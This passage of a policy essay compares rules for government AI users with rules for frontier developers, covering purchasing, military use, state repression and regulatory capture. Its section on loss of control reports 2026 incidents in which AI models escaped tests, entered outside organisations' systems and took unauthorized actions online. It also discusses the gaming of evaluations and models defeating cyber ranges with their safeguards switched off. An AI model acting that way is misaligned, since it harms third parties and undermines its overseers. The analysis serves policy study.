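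Congress could also preempt state purchasing conditions explicitly, because the doctrine is mainly a way of interpreting what Congress meant. But the White House order against state AI laws told officials drafting a preemption bill not to preempt states' own procurement and use of AI. If Congress agrees, it could bar California for three years from requiring tests during training but still let the state require tests of every model it buys.

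## Which catastrophic risks each set of rules reaches

Purchasing conditions take effect when a government buys a frontier model, which has usually existed for months by then. This timing limits which catastrophes each kind of rule can prevent, because some could begin before anyone outside the company has used the model, while others could happen only once a government uses it.

### One model, five stages

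Suppose a California company with $5 billion in yearly revenue starts training a general-purpose model on 4 January 2027. The training run uses 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and the company plans to sell the model in the United States and Europe.

1. **Training, January to March.** Developer laws apply first. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the company as soon as it starts such a large training run, so it needs a published safety framework. It must also notify the European Commission. None of this requires an outsider to examine the model.
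2. **Internal use, April to June.** The company's engineers use the model to write code and run experiments. Developer laws are still the only AI safety rules that apply. The company sends California a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, so officials might not read about this model until July.
3. **Pre-release testing, June.** The company invites outside experts to look for dangerous abilities. SB 53 makes it disclose how far outsiders took part but doesn't require it to invite any. Europe's voluntary code asks for outside evaluators in most cases. Government testers also depend on an invitation.
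4. **Sale to an agency, 1 July.** A benefits agency buys early access through GSA, whose contract clause now applies. M-25-21 also requires the agency to test the model before relying on it to decide claims. If an army unit bought the model for a weapon, M-25-21 would not apply, and a separate national security memorandum would.
5. **Wide public use, from August.** Developer laws require the company to report serious incidents, and criminal law applies to people who misuse the model. Rules for agencies cover none of these new users.

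The first rule about government use applies almost six months after training began and three months after the company's staff started using the model. A government-first plan that regulated only agencies would leave safety decisions during that period to the company.

### Six risks and three kinds of rule

The table rates American rules for government users, GSA's clause, and the developer laws of California, New York and the European Union. "Partial" means a binding duty addresses the risk but leaves large gaps. "Weak" means the effect is voluntary, indirect or limited to a small part of the risk. No rule rates higher than "Partial".

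| Risk | Rules for government users | GSA clause | Developer laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a company | None | None | Partial |
| Theft of a model | Weak | None | Partial |
| Cyberattacks or weapons-making by outsiders | None | Weak | Partial |
| Military use | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Domestic repression or seizure of power | Partial | None | None |
| Open-weight or foreign models | Weak | Weak | Weak |

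### Loss of control inside a company

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. No incident in 2026 was that serious, but several companies temporarily lost control of tests.

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test, Anthropic checked its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. Meta also disclosed a containment failure, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's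 AI*).

In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore better evidence of poor containment and poor judgment than of AI systems pursuing their own goals. But Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe.

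No rule for government users could have applied to these company tests, and GSA's clause normally excludes a supplier's internal AI. Developer laws do cover internal use, though none of the breakouts triggered a report under SB 53. Another weakness is that SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so incidents can go unreported if a company doesn't look for them. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, and the company found it about seven months later.

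Governments can also lose control of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing it without its usual safeguards. The model then took unauthorized actions online. M-25-21 probably wouldn't cover a similar test at CAISI, because the memo excludes most research. A short rule on how government laboratories contain dangerous models would fill this gap and would belong in a government-first plan.

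In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue things their developers don't want, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an outside evaluation group, published its assessment of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the rating was right for Anthropic's models as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

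If METR is right, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless safeguards improve too. But METR's October review was fairly light. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next assessments, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic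 said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

A developer law could give reviewers a right of access and let a regulator see information the public can't, but specifying what reviewers should measure would still be difficult. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. The developer laws get a "partial" rating because they cover the right companies at the right time but can't yet show that a model is safe.

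### Theft of a model

In 2026 outsiders gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can cut off that kind of access, but a thief who has copied the model's weights can run the model on other computers indefinitely.

SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights, but they don't have to report it if a foreign spy agency copies a model and uses it quietly without hurting anyone. Europe's code of practice handles this better by asking for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, which includes the theft of weights.

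Intelligence agencies know more about foreign spies than any AI company, so the government can help companies a great deal in guarding against them. A national security memorandum from June 2026 told officials to offer "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint exercises to test their defenses. I rate the memorandum "weak" only because a company can refuse the help. I rate GSA's clause "none" because it protects the government's data rather than the developer's model.

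### Cyberattacks and weapons-making by outsiders

A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can let an AI system attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

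| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra needed a little over a third of the time and money its predecessor did. But real companies are harder targets in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the test network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

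The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions, which have them on, should be much harder to misuse. The developer controls these important safeguards, and a rule for agencies can't stop a criminal from getting around them. GSA's clause helps slightly because it requires a supplier to tell the government about changes that weaken a model's safeguards, and a fix might reach other customers too.

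Developer laws let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking under its own framework, and the institute's results support that rating. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within about a week, and the results came out on 1 December. The institute is a research body, so it had no power to delay the release, whatever it found.

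Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. Developers can't report a gap they haven't found, so a law requiring them to test safeguards regularly would do more good than one requiring faster reporting.

### Military use

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the main public instruction on military and intelligence AI. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024.

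A framework issued with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses each year and apply minimum safeguards. NSM-25 also dealt with developers, by making the office now called CAISI the main contact for voluntary tests of companies' models.

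NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Its public text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor CAISI. Limits on nuclear use may remain in other policies or in the memo's classified annex.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That seems right, though NSPM-11 does contain safeguards. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, orders standard methods for testing it, and forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech. It also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to do three things:

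- Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Write a policy for AI in national security systems, as consistent with M-25-21 as they consider appropriate.
- Issue the classified annex.

The second of these could matter most, because it could extend something like M-25-21's minimum practices to the systems it excludes. But NSPM-11 doesn't require officials to publish the policy, and the words "to the extent appropriate" give them a lot of discretion.

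Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. This has a good military reason, since a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. The rule would also make it harder for the head of an AI company to use a hidden control over the army's models. But it removes a possible check on the government, because a developer that discovered an illegal use couldn't turn the model off on its own.

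Under NSPM-11, officials answer mainly to their own chain of command. If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly broken the memo's policies, it must report the exception to two White House advisers, not to Congress. Congressional committees and inspectors general can still investigate, often in secret. The public knows much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks, but the Pentagon, unlike civilian agencies, doesn't list its individual uses of AI.

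This is enough for a "partial" rating because the memo binds military agencies, even if outsiders can't tell how well they comply. GSA's clause is weak here because it applies only to purchases through GSA, and the Pentagon has its own agreements with leading developers. Developer laws help a little, since a model tested for sabotage should also be safer when an army uses it. But SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

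### Domestic repression and seizure of power

M-25-21 covers many of the civilian uses that could support repression, though agencies have a poor record of following it. NSPM-11 covers national security systems but forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". The crime-search system that O'Keefe worries about would use data the government had collected lawfully, so NSPM-11 might not prohibit it.

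EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memo of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little harsh, since commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law. But the memo creates no rights enforceable in court, so a victim of surveillance would have to rely on older laws.

Europe has stricter rules on some of these uses. The AI Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Those bans bind public authorities, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Institute for Law & AI notes that national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

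American developer laws hardly address this risk because they measure catastrophe in casualties and property damage, which a coup may not cause. GSA's clause is also rated "none", and it could increase the risk if it overrode a supplier's own ban on mass surveillance.

Neither set of rules adequately covers hidden loyalties, because an agency might never detect one and SB 53 doesn't specifically require the developer to look. A law could require developers to check for hidden loyalties and agencies to refuse models that hadn't passed the check, which would work better than either duty alone.

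### Open-weight and foreign models

Developer laws can't recall weights that a company has already published, and they do little about a foreign laboratory that ignores them.

If Ball is right that today's most advanced abilities will become far cheaper to train within 6 to 18 months, much smaller developers could match Astra's hacking skills between about June 2027 and June 2028. Some might publish their models' weights without safeguards.

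Rules for agencies apply no matter which model an agency chooses. M-25-21 requires a benefits office to test a downloaded Chinese model just as it would an American one, but this testing protects only the people affected by the office's decisions. GSA's clause binds the contractor that runs an open-weight model but usually not the developer that trained it.

NSPM-11 encourages national security agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. An agency that runs an open-source model on its own computers doesn't depend on a vendor, which is useful in a war, but it also has no vendor that might notice misuse.

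### Does each order leave one kind of catastrophe uncovered?

Government-first rules mostly miss disasters that start in companies, as critics can point out, because an agency rule can't secure a company's test environment. Developer-first rules are open to a similar criticism. They mostly miss abuses by the state, since a company's safety plan can't decide whom the police may watch.

Today's rules do worse than the charge suggests. M-25-21 is a government-first rule, but it excludes military and intelligence systems, where the worst abuses of state power would probably begin. It is designed to stop an agency from wrongly cutting off someone's benefits, which is a worthwhile aim, but such an error is not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Developer laws do address catastrophes, but they did not cover the clearest warning signs of 2026 because nobody had died.

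The order in which a country passes rules for government users and private developers is a poor guide to which catastrophes those rules cover. O'Keefe's plan for votes in Congress would cover much more of the risk on the government side than M-25-21 does, and California's proposals for independent tests during training would cover more of the developer side than SB 53. Neither would do much about a dangerous model from abroad.

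### Which gap is harder to repair?

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies classify their AI uses partly by how reversible an error would be. The same test is useful for comparing the two gaps, because some harms can't be undone no matter who causes them.

A company's failure could do permanent harm. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic or retrieve every copy of stolen model weights. But unless the disaster destroyed the government too, legislators could still pass a better law. California, for example, began responding to the Hugging Face hack within months.

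After a seizure of power, the people who broke the rules would control the institutions meant to remedy the violation. Courts and legislatures can sometimes recover if they act quickly. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into parliament and voted against it within about three hours, and he lifted it a few hours later. Some of the soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers would have had a much harder time against machines that obeyed every order.

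In most cases, this makes the gap in rules for the state harder to repair afterwards. The exception is a complete loss of control over AI, which could leave no human institution able to repair anything. That possibility is a strong argument against delaying rules for developers.

Most public evidence of near misses comes from companies, whose models repeatedly reached real systems in 2026. There is no comparable public record for classified networks, but that is weak evidence of safety because agencies wouldn't have to publish such incidents. Based on what is known, the developer gap seems more likely to cause serious harm soon, but the state gap would be harder to close once someone had exploited it.

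Congress could narrow the gap in rules on government use before deciding whether to bind government users or private developers first. It could require the administration to give the armed services and intelligence committees the new policy on national security systems, the classified annex and every exception reported under NSPM-11. This would require few of the technical experts needed to test frontier models, and the committees already handle classified material.

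## Regulatory capture and the government's conflict of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to regulate. Whoever Congress regulates first will try to influence the rules. AI companies can lobby for weak laws, or for strict ones that hurt their rivals, and agencies can write themselves exemptions. The US government also has a conflict of interest because it buys and uses AI while supervising the companies that sell it.

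### Why a small group can beat the public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with him, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

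One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which raised what Americans paid for petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. That was roughly $25 per person, so hardly anyone had a reason to study the policy, let alone campaign against it. The oil companies gained enough to defend it with money and organization. A politician who voted against them would win few votes for it and might face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

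Stigler also asked why the refiners didn't demand $2.5 billion in cash subsidies, which would have been worth as much to them. He answered that new refiners would have entered the business to share the subsidy. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. The board that regulated American airlines had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

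Later economists softened the theory. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), Sam Peltzman argued that a rule can benefit the public and still favor large companies. His examples include the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer but whose compliance costs drove out many smaller ones.

### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) examines how regulatory capture might happen with AI. Under its definition, capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy that harms the public interest, so persuading legislators to fix a badly written rule does not count.

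The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Route | Interviews that raised it | Example |
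|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies' own safety policies become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies supply research money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
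| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm promises to fund friendly candidates |

Interviewees disagreed about how much it matters when officials take industry jobs. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from European rules, which would have helped the company. In a more recent American example, a former counsel to Vice President Vance wrote the lobbying firm BGR's analysis of President Trump's June order on AI (BGR, 2026). Such a person may understand the subject very well, but clients are also paying for the connections.

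Officials can turn down a lobbyist's hospitality more easily than they can avoid depending on industry for information. If they don't understand a model, they have to ask someone who does, and that person usually works for a developer. Dickinson argues that this dependence is a reason to distrust new AI rules in general.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried much more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect leading companies. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of them thought developers weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't turned AI into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

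The study counts how many experts mentioned a route, which is weak evidence of how well the route works. The sample was small and not random, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. A later study, reported in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 news stories about AI summits and the EU's AI Act. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But companies are entitled to make that argument, and it may sometimes be right, so the count of 249 probably overstates capture as Wei and colleagues define it.

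One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers steer attention away from police, military and surveillance uses of AI. Others said that companies push for rules on particular uses of AI to avoid rules on general-purpose models, or try to move duties from developers to deployers. A developer might therefore be happy with strict rules for government agencies if they replaced rules for developers, as they would under Crews's plan to regulate government "instead."

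### Spending on both sides

Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. But AI companies don't all want the same thing, and by the 2026 elections they were funding both sides of the argument.

Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two networks:

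| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president and his wife | Anthropic and its chief executive |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

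Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. By the slightly lower count in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on his in June. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The condition limits how the money can be used directly, but a gift for other work can free up other funds for campaigning. Leading the Future's money was harder to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

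All this money bought less than its donors hoped. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stigler's theory helps explain these results, because it relies on an inattentive public, and by November many voters were paying attention. Companies probably have a bigger advantage on technical questions that few people will ever vote on, such as what counts as a reportable incident under SB 53.

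### Do rules for developers protect incumbents?

Critics of developer-first rules often say the leading companies want regulation to keep out competitors. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

Both men had interests of their own. Meta was giving away model weights that strict rules might have stopped it from releasing, and Sacks is a technology investor. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because the accusers have such interests, but those accusations can still be right.

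Supporters of developer rules reply that thresholds spare small companies. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, a start-up below the threshold would avoid most of that cost. A company just above it would spend 1 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, at its recent revenue rate, would spend less than 0.01 percent. The law therefore protects the newest competitors but puts a small extra burden on a mid-sized one that is starting to catch up.

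They also reply that large companies have fought such laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Meta refused to sign Europe's code of practice, and Leading the Future's donors paid for the campaign against Bores. These companies and donors would hardly have done this if they expected the rules to protect them. Ball, who dislikes central regulation for other reasons, adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades.

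The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better, since it has supported regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company might want its current practices written into law, because it would pay little extra while its competitors would have to match them. SB 53 roughly fits that description, because the major developers already published safety frameworks. But a law that suits Anthropic can still be good for the public, and requiring developers to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

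A license, by contrast, would keep out any company that couldn't get one. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of control over entry. Established developers would also know the licensing office and have staff to deal with it. The charge of capture is therefore weak against laws like SB 53 but serious against the licenses that Anderljung and colleagues discussed, especially since several of those authors worked for leading developers.

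### Who captures rules for agencies?

Government-first rules are open to capture too. The clearest risk is that an agency becomes dependent on a supplier. A company can sell AI to the government for almost nothing, as Anthropic and Google did. It can then wait until officials have built their work around the tool. The agency then has little reason to find a serious fault, because it would have to stop using the tool.

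M-25-22 tells agencies to avoid relying on one vendor, but that is difficult once a system is in use. When the Pentagon decided that Anthropic's Claude was a security risk, it still gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Suppliers also help write purchasing rules. Their comments helped narrow GSA's contract clause, though civil liberties groups also preferred the final version. Removing the first draft's "any lawful Government purpose" license wasn't capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. Requiring reports of only "material" failures, instead of any known failure, looks more like capture because suppliers gain from the change and the public probably doesn't.

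The agencies themselves may be a bigger problem than their suppliers. Stigler's reasoning about industries also applies to a government office that wants to keep a useful tool. The office cares a great deal about whether the tool counts as high-impact, while the people it might harm are scattered, and many don't know it exists. When ICE decides that its own software isn't "the" principal basis for a decision, it weakens the rule without any lobbying.

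### The Anthropic dispute

When a government both buys and supervises AI, it wants as few restrictions as possible on a product it sometimes has to restrict. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest example of what can go wrong as a result.

The department began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe how the relationship broke down:

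1. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
3. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".
4. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal.

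Besides ending a contract, the government told every federal agency between 27 February and 3 March to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. It also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department had relied on two different statutes for its designations, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company had to fight in two courts. They disagreed:

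| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court in California | Defense contracting law | Blocked the designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | California | Defense contracting law | Set the designation aside |
| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

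In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She called the official record justifying its actions "slim". But the appeals court majority in Washington thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed that AI is unpredictable. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

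Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable argument for the department's side, that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But that is a reason to buy from someone else. The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels, as noted on the law blog Notice & Comment. Banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic mostly punishes the company and doesn't make any weapon more reliable.

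On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, also thinks the ruling will worry other contractors (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the September decision stands and the Pentagon can exclude Claude, while GSA offers Claude to civilian agencies at a discount.

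Both sides of the debate can use this case. Anthropic's two limits were, in effect, rules for a government user. The company tried to enforce them by contract because it didn't think the law went far enough, which supports the government-first view that Congress should write such rules. But Anthropic could ask for limits only because it controlled the model, and the government responded with powers that could scare off the company's other customers. A developer that saw this would have good reason to accept the next "any lawful use" term.

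### The June order and informal licensing

On 2 June 2026, while the two lawsuits continued, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to share their most capable models with the government voluntarily. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly this procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
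2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. It was also milder than an earlier draft, which President Trump declined to sign on 21 May. BGR says he reportedly declined after Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, raised concerns. One well-connected investor may therefore have influenced the policy more than months of public comments would have, whether or not his advice was good.

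Within two weeks the government took a much harsher approach. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July.

Next, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

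Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when its developer can release it to everyone. Developers may legally refuse to take part, but they know what happened to Anthropic. The Center is liberal and strongly critical of the president, but Ball, from a very different political tradition, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in his Hyperdimensional essay.

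The White House denies this. An official said it doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Just Security adds that courts would quickly block a mandatory system because Congress hasn't authorized one. But this helps only companies willing to sue, and industry executives said skipping the voluntary review would be risky, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for the few companies whose models qualify, though the licensing is loose, with no published way to apply or appeal.

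Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A government needs some way to stop the release of a very dangerous model, and a developer with billions at stake shouldn't make that decision alone. He objects to the secrecy. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but still hadn't published it by 13 October, when Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He imagines a White House that secretly picks the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leaves out the Democrats just before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no easy way to find out if it did.

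According to leaked details reported by Ramkumar, the framework exempts American open-weight models. The exemption may help start-ups and researchers, and it also helps large companies such as Nvidia. It is backwards as a safety rule, because nobody can recall open-weight models after release, which makes testing them beforehand even more important.

Using the NSA as the tester also creates a possible conflict of interest. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use the models it judges. The order calls for limits on how the government uses models it receives, but outsiders can't check those limits while the framework is secret. The government may also have too few experts outside the NSA. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had hired nobody for this work and called its approach "almost vibes-based",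 according to PYMNTS.

### Which safeguards fit which problem

No single safeguard would deal with all of this. For example, a rule against lobbyists buying dinner for officials would not stop a secretary of war who wants to punish a supplier.

| Problem | Most useful safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for weak rules | Published records of officials' meetings; early access for outside groups | Experts expect disclosure alone to have little effect |
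| Rules that keep out rivals | Size thresholds; disclosure duties in place of licenses where possible | The most dangerous models may still need approval |
| Officials who expect industry jobs | Waiting periods before they can join or lobby for AI companies | Experts may avoid government work |
| Reliance on companies for information | Well-funded public testers with a legal right of access | Too few qualified people |
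| Reliance on one vendor | A second supplier, tested and ready to take over | Higher cost |
| Agencies that exempt themselves | Outside review of each exemption | Secrecy around national security |
| Retaliation or favoritism by the government | Published standards, deadlines, court review and reports to Congress | Judges often defer to the executive on security |

The public testers are probably worth the most, because they could tell legislators when a company exaggerates the cost of a safeguard and tell an agency when a tool it favors doesn't work. But they need some independence from the government's buyers. CAISI, which might do the job, already helps GSA evaluate products for agencies. An office that has recommended a model to agencies may be reluctant to announce that the model is dangerous. Congress could give the two jobs to separate teams with separate budgets, or set up the independent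 research office that O'Keefe proposes.

Conner would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under a 30-day limit, for example, the Commerce Department could have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to publish a reason and persuade a judge to extend the ban beyond 12 July. These requirements would hinder the government very little in a real emergency, but they would make it harder for officials to use a safety power against a company they dislike for other reasons.

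The September ruling suggests that courts alone won't be enough. Judges are cautious about overruling a defense secretary on security, particularly when the statute is vague. Congress could make their job easier by stating which military and surveillance uses of AI are illegal. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would then be much less alarming, and a developer wouldn't have to risk its business to keep its model out of a mass surveillance program.

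## Does regulating one group first lead to regulating the other?

If Congress wrote limits on military and surveillance uses of AI next year, it would probably have to postpone rules for developers. Plenty of people on both sides could accept either order if they were sure the second law would follow. Part of the argument over whom to regulate first is therefore a disagreement about what legislators would do after passing the first law.

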